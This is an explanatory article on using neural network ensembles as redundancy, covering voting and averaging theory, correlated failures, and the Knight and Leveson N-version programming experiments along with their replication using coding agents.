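# Neural network ensembles as redundancy: how independent their errors are and when combining them improves reliability

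## Redundancy, neural network ensembles and independent errors

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on many numbers, called weights. A training procedure sets the weights from examples, so no programmer has to write the rules. A neural network ensemble is a group of networks, called members, that all perform the same task, with a fixed rule that combines their outputs into one answer. An ensemble usually makes fewer mistakes than its members make alone, and a research literature on ensembles has grown up since Hansen and Salamon's 1990 paper. The idea comes from redundancy in engineering, where several components do the same job so that the system keeps working when some of them fail.

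### Masking a fault and detecting one

The standard example has three identical hardware units and a voter. The units receive the same input, and the voter passes on any output that at least two of them produce. Lyons and Vanderkulk (1962), in *The Use of Triple-Modular Redundancy to Improve Computer Reliability*, calculated the reliability of this arrangement. If each unit works with probability R and the units fail independently, all three work with probability R³. Exactly one fails with probability 3R²(1 − R), since any of the three could be the one that fails. The trio works in either case, so its reliability is 3R² − 2R³. In an example from Saltzer and Kaashoek's *Principles of Computer System Design* (2009), units with reliability 0.999 give the trio a reliability of 0.999997, which cuts the probability of failure from one in a thousand to three in a million.

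Voting lowers reliability if each unit's own reliability, R, is below 0.5. Lyons and Vanderkulk considered a computer that must run for as long as its mean time to failure, which it has a probability of about 0.37 of doing. Voting among three complete copies lowers that probability to 0.31. Dividing the computer into 60 modules and triplicating each one raises it to 0.95, provided the voters never fail.

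Redundancy can mask a fault by outvoting the faulty unit, so the system keeps working normally. It can also detect faults, which takes only two units. Saltzer and Kaashoek describe a design called pair-and-compare, in which a comparator checks the outputs of two units given the same input and reports a failure as soon as the outputs differ. The comparison doesn't show which unit is right, so the comparator can't supply the correct answer, but it can stop a wrong one from going any further. Aircraft makers need both uses. Traverse, Lacaze and Souyris, in *Airbus Fly-by-Wire*, state two separate requirements for the flight controls: the system must not put out erroneous signals, and it must stay available. Sommerville (2004), in *Software Engineering Case Studies*, shows how the Airbus computers try to meet the first requirement. Each computer contains a command unit and a monitor unit, with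 separate hardware and different software, and a comparator checks their results against each other.

Both uses carry over to neural networks. If one of three networks reading a medical scan misses a tumour, the other two can outvote it, or the system can refer the scan to a doctor because the networks disagree. A mistake that all three share defeats both uses, since the voter accepts it and the comparator detects no disagreement. Saltzer and Kaashoek note a worse case in hardware, where two of three units fail in the same way and the voter flags the only working unit for repair.

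Hardware engineers could often assume that parts would rarely fail together, because parts wear out at different times. Software does not wear out, and every copy of a program with a bug gives the same wrong answer. Software engineers therefore tried having separate teams write separate versions, a method called N-version programming. Sharkey and Sharkey (1997), in *Combining diverse neural nets*, drew a parallel between this approach and combining neural networks. Copying a trained network gives no protection against its errors, so the redundancy has to come from training more networks.

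### Why two training runs differ

Training usually begins with random weights. Each step feeds the network a small batch of examples, compares its outputs with the correct answers, and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. This repeats for thousands or millions of steps. Many different settings of the weights fit the training examples about equally well, and the one a run reaches depends on the starting weights, the order of the examples, and which examples the data set happened to contain. Two networks that agree on every training example can still disagree on a new one, because the training examples don't determine the right answer for other inputs.

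The software normally generates all the random choices in a training run from a number called the seed. Besides the starting weights and the data order, *Measuring Deep Learning Performance* (2026) lists dropout, which switches off random parts of the network at each step, and random alterations of the training examples. The choices that a different seed changes vary between experiments. In *Late-Layer Fusion is Enough* (2026), the seed changed the starting weights and the dropout, but every run went through the data in the same order.

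Which of these choices varies may matter less than one would think. *The FID Lottery* (2026) tested this by retraining an image-generating network with only one source of randomness free to vary at a time. Varying the starting weights alone reproduced 67% of the full spread in image-quality scores between runs, varying the data order alone 51%, and varying the noise that the training method adds at each step 77%. If the sources contributed separately, the squares of these shares would add up to 100%, but they add up to 130%, so the sources overlap. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025) found much the same in ensembles of language models, where changing only the starting weights or only the data order gave most of the benefit of changing both.

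Training runs that start from the same random seed can still give different results. *Beyond Model Capacity* (2026) trained networks to choose share portfolios by trial and error, and repeated runs from a single seed covered 70% of the range of test returns that a hundred seeds produced. The graphics chip does not always add numbers in the same order, which causes tiny rounding differences that could grow over 1,200 rounds of training. This seems to be an extreme case. *The FID Lottery* ran the same check with 24 retrainings and traced the spread in its results to the intended random draws, with rounding differences playing no important part.

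The portfolio experiment also shows that runs can differ widely in overall score while making almost the same decisions case by case, so a spread in scores does not show that they are independent. Two runs from the same starting weights held 13.67 of their 15 positions in common, and nearly identical portfolios could still earn very different returns.

### Three ways to build an ensemble

The method that needs the least data is to train every member on the whole data set and vary only the random seed. When the networks have many layers, researchers call the result a deep ensemble. Kim and colleagues built theirs from language models that differed only in the seed, which set both the starting weights and the data order.

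Bagging, short for bootstrap aggregating, trains each ensemble member on its own bootstrap sample of one data set. *Ensemble Learning* (Dietterich, 2002) describes forming each sample by drawing m examples at random, with replacement, from a set of m. The chance that a given example is never drawn is (1 − 1/m)^m, or about 37% for large m, so a bootstrap sample contains about 63% of the distinct examples. About 63% of the distinct examples in one member's sample also appear in any other member's sample. Bagged networks usually start from different random weights as well, so comparing them with networks that differ only in random seed measures the benefit of resampling minus the loss from training each member on fewer distinct examples.

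With independent training sets, each member learns from examples drawn afresh from the same source. This comes closest to the engineer's picture of separately made parts, but ten members need ten times the data, all of which could be used to train one network instead. Resampling one set is no substitute, because if a set of road photographs contains none taken at night, every bootstrap sample of it lacks them too, whereas a fresh set might include some. But fresh sets do not remove everything the members share. The people who label the examples may make the same mistake in every set, and all the networks may have the same design.

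Builders can also vary the members more drastically. Dietterich describes a project that combined 32 networks to find volcanoes on Venus, using 8 subsets of the input measurements and 4 network sizes.

### Averaging and voting

If the members output numbers, such as forecasts of tomorrow's temperature, the ensemble usually averages them. A classifier, a network that sorts inputs into classes, normally gives a probability for each class, and an ensemble can average those probabilities and choose the class with the highest result. Kim and colleagues averaged the logits, the raw scores behind the probabilities. This is equivalent to taking the geometric mean of the members' probabilities and rescaling, so a single member that assigns a word a probability near zero can greatly lower the ensemble's probability for that word.

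A majority vote counts only each member's first choice, not its probabilities, and a class wins if it gets more than half of the votes. In a plurality vote, the class with the most votes wins, even if it has fewer than half. The two rules always agree when there are two classes and an odd number of members, but they can differ when there are ten classes. If seven networks classify a handwritten digit and three output 4, two output 7 and two output 9, then 4 wins the plurality vote but no class has a majority. A system that can call on a human can use the lack of a majority as a signal to do so.

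Averaging and voting can also choose different classes. Suppose three members give one of two classes probabilities of 0.9, 0.4 and 0.4. The average is 0.57, so averaging chooses that class. Two of the three members give the other class a higher probability, so voting chooses the other class.

### The ideal case

Let an ensemble have N members, with N odd, and let each be wrong on a share p of inputs, independently of the rest. The majority vote fails when at least (N + 1)/2 members are wrong together, and the probability of that is the upper tail of a binomial distribution:

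$$P(\text{majority fails}) = \sum_{k=(N+1)/2}^{N} \binom{N}{k}\, p^k (1-p)^{N-k}$$

For three members at 10% error this is 3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³, or 2.8%. It is the formula for the three hardware units again, with p in place of 1 − R. Dietterich, in *Ensemble Methods in Machine Learning*, uses a larger example, in which 21 members each have an error rate of 30%. At least eleven must be wrong at once for the vote to fail, which happens on 2.6% of inputs. The same sum gives the other figures here:

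| Error rate of each member | Vote of 3 fails | Vote of 5 fails | Vote of 21 fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.8% | 0.9% | 0.0001% |
| 30% | 21.6% | 16.3% | 2.6% |
| 60% | 64.8% | 68.3% | 82.6% |

Adding members makes the ensemble more reliable if each member's error rate is below 50%, and less reliable if it is above 50%. With more than two classes, the formula slightly overestimates the ensemble's error rate because it counts every input on which the correct class lacks a majority as an error. On some of these inputs, the wrong votes are split among several classes, so the system can report that it has no answer, or a plurality vote may still pick the correct class.

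The figures in the first two rows make ensembles look like an attractive way to improve reliability. Combining twenty-one mediocre classifiers produces a good one, and combining twenty-one good ones produces a nearly infallible one, but only if the classifiers make their errors independently.

### Independent training and independent failure

Two members of an ensemble fail independently if knowing that one got a randomly chosen input wrong doesn't change the probability that the other did too. Then P(both fail) = P(first fails) × P(second fails), so if each has a 10% error rate, both are wrong on 1% of inputs. Suppose instead that a tenth of the inputs are blurred photographs, and that each network fails on exactly those. Each still has a 10% error rate, but both are wrong on 10% of inputs, because whenever one fails, the photograph is blurred and the other fails too. With a third network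 that has the same weakness, a majority vote would still be wrong on 10% of inputs, compared with 2.8% if the three failed independently.

Nothing in this example requires any contact between the networks. Different teams could have trained them in different countries, with different seeds and on different data. Independent training is a fact about procedure, namely that no run made use of another run's random choices or results. Independent failure is a fact about outcomes on the inputs that the system meets. Sharkey and Sharkey put the point in terms of weights: two networks may have different weights and have needed different amounts of training, but if they fail on the same test inputs they represent the same solution. (Their ideal in fact goes beyond independence. If no two members of a trio are ever wrong on the same input, the majority is never wrong at all.)

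Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, drew the same distinction for conventional programs and proved that versions chosen independently do not in general fail independently. An experiment from the same period supports this result. Knight and Leveson recount in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that students at two universities separately wrote 27 programs to one specification, and that all of them were run on a million inputs. A statistical test rejected independence at the 99% confidence level. The average program failed on 0.07% of inputs and the average vote of three on 0.004%, a roughly seventeenfold reduction. If failures had been independent, the vote's failure rate would have been at most about 0.00015%, more than twenty times lower than the observed rate.

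Critics of the experiment pointed to a later project in which few faults were identical between versions. Knight and Leveson answered that a voter compares outputs, so it matters whether the versions fail on the same inputs, and that many of the faults behind their own coincident failures had looked unrelated in the code. This applies even more to neural networks, which have no readable faults to inspect and whose weights can look nothing alike. A record of seeds and data sets can establish that training was independent, but the members must be tested on the same inputs to show how far their failures are independent. The remaining question is whether independent training, by any of the three methods, makes failures independent enough for an ensemble to be reliable.

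## Theory of voting: why separately built versions still fail together

Eckhardt and Lee based their model of redundant software on the observation that some inputs are harder than others, and Hansen and Salamon applied the model to neural networks in 1990. It shows how often two versions fail together, when a majority vote helps, and the most that any number of voters can achieve.

### Input difficulty

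Eckhardt and Lee treat each software project as a random draw from the population of programs that programmers might write to one specification. The difficulty of an input x, written θ(x), is the share of this population that gives the wrong output for x. All averages below weight inputs by how often the system receives them in use.

A program drawn at random fails on a random input with probability p = E[θ], the average difficulty. Now draw two programs, neither draw affecting the other, and give both the same input x. Each fails with probability θ(x), so both fail with probability θ(x)². On a fixed input the two programs therefore fail independently. But a system in use meets many inputs, and averaging over them gives

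$$P(\text{both fail}) = E[\theta^2] = p^2 + \mathrm{Var}(\theta)$$

The second step uses the definition of variance. Independence would give p², and a variance can't be negative, so the programs fail together at least as often as independence predicts. Eckhardt and Lee's Theorem 2 states that the programs fail independently if and only if θ(x) is the same for every input, apart from inputs that have zero probability of occurring.

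They illustrate this with two similar coins. Under one condition each coin lands tails with probability 0.4, and under another with probability 0.6. If the two conditions are equally likely, each coin lands tails half the time, but both land tails with probability 0.5 × 0.4² + 0.5 × 0.6² = 0.26, slightly more than the 0.25 that independence would give. Neither coin influences the other, so the excess comes entirely from the condition they share.

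The excess can be much larger when failures are rare. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) gives an invented example with four possible programs and five possible inputs. A randomly drawn program fails 0.58% of the time. If failures were independent, two programs would fail together 0.0034% of the time, but in the example they do so 0.37% of the time. So if the first program has just failed, the second has a 64% chance of failing on the same input, because the first failure is strong evidence that the input is a hard one.

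A low failure rate therefore doesn't show that programs fail independently. Independence depends on how evenly failures are spread across inputs, so a population of programs that rarely fail is still far from independent if the failures all fall on the same few inputs. The theorem describes averages over many draws, so two particular programs may by chance never fail on the same input, even if the population has a constant θ.

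### Majority votes and their limit

For a vote among N programs, with N odd, the binomial formula still applies to each input separately. It needs θ(x) in place of the overall error rate, followed by an average over inputs:

$$P_N = E\left[\sum_{k=(N+1)/2}^{N} \binom{N}{k}\, \theta(x)^k\, (1-\theta(x))^{N-k}\right]$$

As N grows, the share of voters that are wrong on x approaches θ(x). The majority is then almost certain to be right if θ(x) is below 1/2 and wrong if it is above 1/2. The failure rate of a very large vote is therefore the share of inputs with θ(x) above 1/2, plus half the share with θ(x) exactly 1/2.

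The table compares three populations, each with an average error rate of 10%. They differ only in how the errors are spread over the inputs.

| Difficulty of the inputs | Both of 2 fail | ρ | Vote of 3 fails | Vote of 21 fails | Limit for many voters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| θ = 0.1 on every input | 1% | 0 | 2.8% | 0.0001% | 0% |
| θ = 1/3 on 30% of inputs, 0 elsewhere | 3.3% | 0.26 | 7.8% | 1.7% | 0% |
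| θ = 0.8 on 12.5% of inputs, 0 elsewhere | 8% | 0.78 | 11.2% | 12.5% | 12.5% |

When every input has a difficulty of 0.1, the members fail independently and voting gives the full benefit of independence. When 30% of inputs have a difficulty of 1/3, three voters remove less than a quarter of the errors. Adding more voters would push the error rate toward zero, because a majority of the population is right on every input. When an eighth of inputs have a difficulty of 0.8, voting increases the error rate, because a single member gets one in five of these inputs right and a majority vote gets fewer.

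The column headed ρ gives the error correlation, with each error counted simply as right or wrong. For two members with the same error rate p,

$$P(\text{both fail}) = p^2 + \rho\, p(1-p)$$

so ρ equals Var(θ) divided by p(1 − p). In the middle row, for example, ρ is (0.0333 − 0.01)/0.09, or 0.26.

The error correlation does not determine how often a vote will fail. Suppose that θ is 0.8 on one input in 22 and 1/15 on all the others. The average error rate is still 10%, with two members failing together on 3.3% of inputs and ρ equal to 0.26, as before. Three voters now fail on 5.3% of inputs, which is better than the 7.8% in the table. But as more voters are added, the failure rate approaches 4.5%, whereas for the population in the table it would approach zero. Measuring ρ between pairs of members can't distinguish these cases. For similar reasons, Eckhardt and Lee doubted that a single correlation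 coefficient could describe coincident errors, and worked with the whole distribution of θ.

They also calculated how much the assumption of independence underestimates the number of programs needed at the low failure rates that aircraft require. In their main example, about 99% of inputs cause no program to fail, no input has a difficulty above 10%, and the average failure rate is 2 in 10,000. If failures were independent, a vote among five programs would fail less than once in a billion inputs. Under their model, reaching the same level takes seventeen programs. Voting still improves reliability because every input's difficulty is well below 50%, but adding programs reduces failures far more slowly than it would if failures were independent.

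An ensemble can also be too large. Adding voters reduces failures on inputs with a difficulty below 1/2 but increases them on those with a difficulty above 1/2. In another of Eckhardt and Lee's examples, overall reliability peaks at seven voters. The last row of the table also shows that an average error rate below 50% no longer guarantees that voting helps. If no input has a difficulty above 1/2, a vote is on average at least as reliable as a single version.

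### Drawing networks instead of programs

For neural networks, the population is every network that a training procedure could produce, and training with a new seed draws one of them. Members trained with independent seeds fail independently on any one photograph, but their failures are correlated across photographs of varying difficulty. The model suits networks better than programmers because a random number generator comes very close to providing independence on a fixed input, while Littlewood and colleagues suggest that even this kind of independence may be unattainable for human teams.

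With more than two classes and a plurality vote, the limit changes slightly. A very large ensemble gives whichever answer the training procedure produces most often for each input, so it fails on inputs where that answer is wrong, and adding members trained from new seeds doesn't correct those failures.

The population also depends on what varies between runs. In a deep ensemble the seed varies but the training set stays the same. Let θ_D(x) be the share of networks trained on data set D that get x wrong, and let θ(x) be its average over all the data sets that the builders might have collected. Two members that share a data set fail together with probability

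$$P(\text{both fail}) = p^2 + \mathrm{Var}(\theta) + E_x\big[\mathrm{Var}_D(\theta_D(x))\big]$$

The last term measures how much a network's chance of failing on an input varies with the training set drawn. It disappears when members have independent training sets of the same size. Bagging may change the size of this term but can't remove it, since all the members still depend on one original set. Independent training sets don't change Var(θ), so they can't by themselves make failures independent. Experiments are needed to determine which of the two terms is larger.

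Popov and Littlewood (2004), in *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software*, point out that when two programs are debugged together, the choice of tests affects both, so one can no longer simply treat them as independent draws from a population.

### Different methods with different weaknesses

So far every member has come from the same population. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the model to versions from different development methods, such as different programming languages or testing regimes. Each method has its own difficulty function, because what is hard for one method may be easy for another. If one version comes from method A and one from method B,

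$$P(\text{both fail}) = E[\theta_A \theta_B] = p_A p_B + \mathrm{Cov}(\theta_A, \theta_B)$$

Unlike a variance, a covariance can be negative, and it can be zero even when difficulty varies between inputs. Suppose that each method has a difficulty of 1/3 on 30% of inputs and 0 elsewhere. If the same 30% is hard for both, the two versions fail together on 3.3% of inputs, as before. If only 9% of inputs are hard for both, the versions fail together on 1%, the same rate as if they failed independently. If the hard inputs don't overlap at all, the versions never fail together, which is better than independence.

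A pair with one version from each method fails together no more often than the average of a pair from A and a pair from B, because (θ_A − θ_B)² can't be negative. It can still fail together more often than a pair from the better method. Littlewood and colleagues describe a manager who picks a second method because its weaknesses are very different, and ends up with a less reliable system because the second method is much worse.

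A majority vote among three versions built by different methods can fail more often than a vote among three versions built by one method, even when the methods have equal error rates. Suppose three separate groups of inputs each make up 5% of the total. Method A always fails on groups 1 and 2, method B on groups 2 and 3, and method C on groups 1 and 3. Each method has an error rate of 10%, and any two of them fail together on only 5% of inputs. But two of the three are wrong on every input in all three groups, so the vote fails on 15%. Three versions from method A alone would fail on 10%. Littlewood and Miller accordingly found no simple rule for choosing methods in a two-out-of-three system. For certain systems that fail only when every version fails, they found that it helps to spread the versions as evenly as possible over the methods.

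The theory allows negative covariance, but there is little sign of it in practice. Littlewood and Miller found a positive correlation in data from Knight and Leveson's experiment. They found a negative correlation in data from an experiment with deliberately planted errors, but Littlewood and colleagues regard that case as rather contrived.

More recent evidence suggests that changing the method brings a partial benefit. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) had twelve language models write programs for 224 problems. Voting among five programs delivered 24% of the reliability gain expected under independence when one model wrote all five, and 44% when at least two models did. Mixing programming languages raised the share from 37% to 44%, and mixing prompt styles made little difference. Despite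 failing less dependently, the mixed-model groups were less reliable overall, passing every test 91% of the time against 94% for single-model groups. This is probably because the stronger models, which had more programs pass the initial screening, supplied more of the single-model groups.

### Twenty-seven programs and a million inputs

The best-known test of independence is Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). It used 27 programs written by students, each of which decided from simulated radar readings whether to launch a missile interceptor. To qualify, each program had to pass its own set of 200 random tests, because a common set might have removed the same faults from all of them. In the main run, Knight and Leveson recorded a failure whenever any of a program's 241 results differed from those of a heavily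 tested reference program.

Six programs never failed, and the worst failed on 9,656 inputs. From each program's own failure rate, Knight and Leveson calculated the probability P that two or more programs would fail on the same input if failures were independent. Over n = 1,000,000 inputs this predicts nP coincident failures, which Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) puts at 127. The observed number, K, was 1,255. The test statistic was

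$$z = \frac{K - nP}{\sqrt{nP(1-P)}} = 100.51$$

against a threshold of 2.33 for rejecting independence.

Most of the coincident failures involved two, three or four programs, but eight programs failed together on two inputs. If the programs failed independently, the expected number of such inputs in a million would be less than one trillionth.

The published counts also allow a rough estimate of the quantities in Eckhardt and Lee's model. On average, a pair of programs failed together on about 13 inputs in a million, more than thirty times the rate expected if their failures were independent. The error correlation was only about 0.02, but when failures are this rare, even a correlation that small can make a reliability calculation badly wrong. No input caused more than 8 of the 27 programs to fail, so the estimated difficulty never exceeds 0.3, and a majority vote among any 17 of the programs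 would have been right on all million inputs. The experiment refuted independence, but it gave no sign of the very hard inputs that limit how far adding voters can reduce the failure rate.

The shared mistakes were subtle. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which is valid in exact arithmetic but not with the limited precision the task required. More than one programmer, when checking whether three points lie on a line, forgot that the angle they form can be 180 degrees as well as zero. This omission made one program fail on 231 inputs and another on 37, and the first program also failed on all 37.

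Knight and Leveson considered several explanations for the common faults. Some parts of the problem may be harder than others, and the students named similar parts when asked what had given them most trouble. Testing may also catch the unusual mistakes and leave the common ones. They thought an ambiguous specification was an unlikely cause, since an earlier experiment had already exposed its flaws. A shared classroom doesn't explain the result either, because in their preliminary analysis every common fault involved programs from both universities.

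### The dispute over the experiment

Algirdas Avizienis, a leading advocate of N-version programming, and several of his former students argued that a better development process would have given a different result. They objected that the programmers were students working without a prescribed method, that 200 acceptance tests were too few, and that a six-page specification (Avizienis's own group had used a 64-page one) left little room for diversity.

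In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that their programs had lower failure rates than any the critics had published for their own. The students had tested their programs before the 200 acceptance tests, and a later study by Shimeall and Leveson found that extensive testing was unlikely to catch the faults that cause correlated failures. The specification was short because it left out the algorithms. The longer one prescribed many of them, which made the programs more alike.

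The strongest part of the reply is a second experiment. A NASA-led group that included one of the critics, John Kelly, collected 20 programs from four universities, developed by a process close to the one the critics recommended. The data again contradicted independence. Voting was still very useful, since the average program failed on 0.6% of inputs and the average three-program vote on 0.02%. The critics could show that a better process might reduce coincident failures, but they had no measurements showing that it made failures independent.

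Knight and Leveson counted a system failure whenever most of the versions were wrong, even if their wrong outputs differed. The critics objected that a voter only passes on a wrong answer if enough versions agree on it. Eckhardt and Lee counted failures the same way as Knight and Leveson, because a flight computer that must always act also fails when it produces no answer. But the objection matters more for neural networks than it did for the missile program. In a system that can refer disagreements to a person, the formulas above overstate the danger of voting.

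### From programmers to networks

*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the missile experiment with the same specification, but with AI systems in place of students. The 48 programs that passed the acceptance tests had 429 coincident failures on a million inputs, compared with 115 expected under independence (z = 29.2). The programs came from five agent systems and were written in three programming languages, but many programs from different systems failed on exactly the same inputs.

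Their counts imply that 18 of the 48 programs failed on one common set of 419 inputs. The usual mistake was computing the circle through three points instead of the smallest circle that contains them. The difficulty of those inputs is thus about 0.38, so a vote of three would fail on them nearly a third of the time, though a large vote would succeed.

The average number of failures fell from 387 for single programs to 131 for votes of three. Much of this improvement came from outvoting one bad program with 10,469 failures. The other 47 programs averaged about 173. Voting is very good at removing failures that only one member has, but far less effective against a mistake that a third of the members share.

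The algebra applies to networks unchanged, because a wrong answer has the same effect on the vote whether it comes from a misunderstanding of geometry or a badly placed decision boundary. The numbers from these experiments may not carry over. The programs failed on a small fraction of a percent of inputs, while a network may fail on several percent, and some of those inputs may be so blurred or so unlike the training data that most networks would get them wrong. Ensembles of networks could therefore reach a limit on how much voting can reduce errors, one that the programs never approached.

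In practice, θ(x) is easier to estimate for networks than for conventional software. Littlewood and colleagues thought it unlikely that anyone could estimate it for a new software project, because that would take a large number of independently written programs. A builder with enough computing power can train fifty networks and count how many get each labelled test input wrong. If forty fail on an input, training another fifty in the same way is very unlikely to help on that input.

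## Theory of averaging: which errors cancel and which remain

Averaging takes into account the size and direction of each member's error, while in a majority vote each member is either right or wrong. A forecast two degrees too high can therefore offset one two degrees too low when they are averaged. The theory is simplest for squared error, the square of the difference between an output and the correct answer.

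### The ensemble against its average member

Suppose that M members give the outputs f₁, …, f_M for one input, that the correct answer is t, and that f̄ is the average of the outputs. Each member's error is the distance from its output to the average plus the distance from the average to the correct answer:

$$f_i - t = (f_i - \bar f) + (\bar f - t)$$

Squaring the right-hand side gives the two squares and the cross term 2(f_i − f̄)(f̄ − t). Averaging over the members removes the cross term, because their deviations from their own average add up to zero. Rearranging the rest gives

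$$(\bar f - t)^2 = \frac{1}{M}\sum_i (f_i - t)^2 - \frac{1}{M}\sum_i (f_i - \bar f)^2$$

In *Neural Network Ensembles, Cross Validation, and Active Learning*, Krogh and Vedelsby (1994) derived the ambiguity decomposition. An ensemble's squared error equals its members' average squared error minus the ambiguity, which is the members' average squared difference from the ensemble's output.

For example, suppose three networks forecast 18, 21 and 24 degrees. The ensemble forecasts 21, and the spread is (9 + 0 + 9)/3 = 6. If the temperature turns out to be 20, the members' squared errors are 4, 1 and 16, which average 7, and the ensemble's is 7 − 6 = 1. If it turns out to be 18, the members' squared errors average 15 and the ensemble's is 15 − 6 = 9, while the first network is exactly right.

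The ensemble therefore never does worse than its average member, but it can do worse than its best one. Brown, Wyatt and colleagues (2004), in *Diversity Creation Methods*, defend averaging because nobody knows in advance which member will be best on a given input, and picking one at random does worse on average. This argument is weaker if one member is better on most inputs, since testing would identify that member. The decomposition also holds for weighted averages, and Krogh and Vedelsby showed that the best weight for a member can be zero if the member is poor enough or too similar to the rest.

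Calculating the spread doesn't require the correct answer, so a builder can measure it on unlabelled inputs. Since the ensemble's squared error can't be negative, the members' average squared error is at least as large as their spread, and strong disagreement always means that some members are badly wrong. Krogh and Vedelsby used this to choose training examples. They took 800 random candidates and requested the label of the one with the most disagreement, which gave a significantly more accurate ensemble than picking inputs at random. Agreement is much weaker evidence that the members are right. If the temperature in the example turns out to be 30, the spread is still 6, but the ensemble's squared error is 81.

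### How correlation limits the gain

The ambiguity decomposition describes one ensemble after training. To compare ways of building ensembles, one needs the expected error over all the data sets and seeds that the builder might have used. Ueda and Nakano (1996), in *Generalization error of ensemble estimators*, derived it from three quantities. On a given input, the bias is the difference between a network's expected output and the correct answer. The variance is the expected squared deviation of its output from that expected output, and the covariance is the expected product of two members' deviations. With each quantity averaged over the members or pairs of members, and leaving out any noise in the answers themselves,

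$$E\big[(\bar f - t)^2\big] = \text{bias}^2 + \frac{1}{M}\,\text{variance} + \left(1 - \frac{1}{M}\right)\text{covariance}$$

The weights come from squaring the sum of M deviations, which produces M squares and M(M − 1) products of different members' deviations, and then dividing by M² because the ensemble averages its members. Brown, Wyatt and Tiňo (2005), in *Managing Diversity in Regression Ensembles*, point out that the economist Harry Markowitz had published an equivalent formula for share portfolios in 1952.

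If every member has variance σ² and every pair has correlation ρ, the covariance is ρσ² and the variance of the average is

$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar f) = \sigma^2\left(\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{M}\right)$$

Here ρ is the correlation between two members' numerical outputs on one fixed input over repeated training. It differs from the correlation used in voting theory, which is between members' right-or-wrong errors over many inputs. The table gives the share of one member's variance that remains after averaging.

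| Correlation ρ | 3 members | 10 members | 100 members | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33.3% | 10% | 1% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 66.7% | 55% | 50.5% | 50% |
| 0.95 | 96.7% | 95.5% | 95.05% | 95% |

When members' errors are positively correlated, the variance of their average cannot fall below ρσ², however many members the ensemble has. Ten members already remove 90% of the variance that an unlimited number could remove. McAfee and Barnes (2025), in *Am I Confused or Is This Confusing?*, saw a similar pattern when they trained ensembles of 100 networks to forecast El Niño, the periodic warming of the tropical Pacific. The forecasts improved up to about 10 to 20 members and then levelled off.

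Negative correlation between members would be better than independence, but in a large ensemble the average correlation can be only slightly negative. *Neural Network Ensembles* (Li, Paffenroth and Berthiaume, 2021) gives a lower bound of −1/(M − 1) for the average correlation between M members, which is −0.11 for ten. At that bound, the formula gives a variance of zero. Members trained by the same procedure with independent seeds never have negative covariance on average, because they are independent apart from what they share, and sharing can only make them vary together.

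Making the members' errors negatively correlated requires joint training. *Managing Diversity in Regression Ensembles* analyses one such method, negative correlation learning, in which each member's training signal is its own error minus a fraction κ of its deviation from the ensemble's output. The members train separately at κ = 0, but at κ = 1 every member receives the ensemble's error as its signal, and the group trains as if it were one large network. Only the average then has to be right, so losing a single member could ruin the output. The ensemble therefore no longer provides redundancy in the engineer's sense.

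### Bias that the members share

The bias term in Ueda and Nakano's formula does not depend on M, the number of networks. Brown and colleagues illustrate this in *Diversity Creation Methods* with networks that learn a sine wave from noisy data and estimate sin(2), which is about 0.909. If their estimates scatter around a value that is too high, adding networks brings the average closer to that value rather than to 0.909. This bias can arise when the networks are too small to represent the function or when every data set contains the same labelling mistakes.

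Even when ρ is zero, bias also makes members' errors correlated across inputs. Suppose ten networks, each trained on its own independent data set, tend to forecast too high on foggy days and too low on windy ones. On any one foggy day, their deviations from the average forecast of networks trained this way are independent, but over a year their errors rise and fall together. This parallels Eckhardt and Lee's result on voting, in which the difficulty of each input has the role that bias has in averaging.

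The correlation between members' numerical errors on a test set therefore reflects both covariance and shared bias. It can still replace ρ in the formula if the members are equally accurate and their errors average zero over the test set. The formula then gives the share of the total squared error that remains after averaging, not just the share of the variance.

Combining different methods can reduce bias. If one method forecasts two degrees too high on average and another two degrees too low, their average has no bias. Wood, Mu and colleagues (2023), in *A Unified Theory of Diversity in Ensemble Learning*, call this reduction the disparity and measure it from the average of the members' squared biases. It is never negative, and it is zero when all members come from the same family of models, such as networks with one architecture that differ only in their random choices. The combination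 can still be more biased than its least biased member. If one method has no bias and the other forecasts four degrees too high on average, their average is two degrees too high.

### Variance from the data and variance from the seed

A network's output varies because the builder might have collected different data and because the seed might have been different. Neal, Mittal and colleagues (2018), in *A Modern Take on the Bias-Variance Tradeoff in Neural Networks*, separate the two with the law of total variance. With D for the data set and S for the seed,

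$$\mathrm{Var}(f) = \underbrace{\mathrm{Var}_D\big(E_S[f \mid D]\big)}_{\text{data variance}} + \underbrace{E_D\big[\mathrm{Var}_S(f \mid D)\big]}_{\text{seed variance}}$$

The data variance is how much the output, averaged over an unlimited number of seeds, varies from one data set to the next. The seed variance is how much the outputs of networks trained on the same data set vary from seed to seed, averaged over data sets.

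A deep ensemble of M members averages over seeds only, so the variance of its output is the data variance plus 1/M of the seed variance. The correlation ρ between its members is the data variance divided by a single member's total variance. If every member has an independent training set and seed, ρ is zero and averaging divides both parts of the variance by M. Bootstrap samples only approximate independent training sets.

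For example, suppose the correct forecast is 20 degrees and the builder was equally likely to collect data set A or data set B. Networks trained on A forecast 24 degrees on average, and networks trained on B forecast 18. The seed moves the forecast one degree up or down, so the possible outputs are 25, 23, 19 and 17. Their mean is 21, so the bias is 1 degree. The data variance is 3² = 9 and the seed variance is 1² = 1, so the expected squared error of a single network is 1 + 9 + 1 = 11.

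Training ten networks on data set A with different seeds gives an average forecast close to 24, and so does training a thousand. Every member forecasts either 23 or 25, so they look reliable even though their average is four degrees off. If ten members instead have independently drawn data sets, some will usually get A and others B, and their average tends to be close to 21. The first row of the table gives the expected squared errors for this case. The second row swaps the two variances, so the data set moves the forecast by one degree and the seed by three.

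| Data variance | Seed variance | One network | Ten seeds, one data set | Ten independent data sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 1 | 11 | 10.1 | 2.0 |
| 1 | 9 | 11 | 2.9 | 2.0 |

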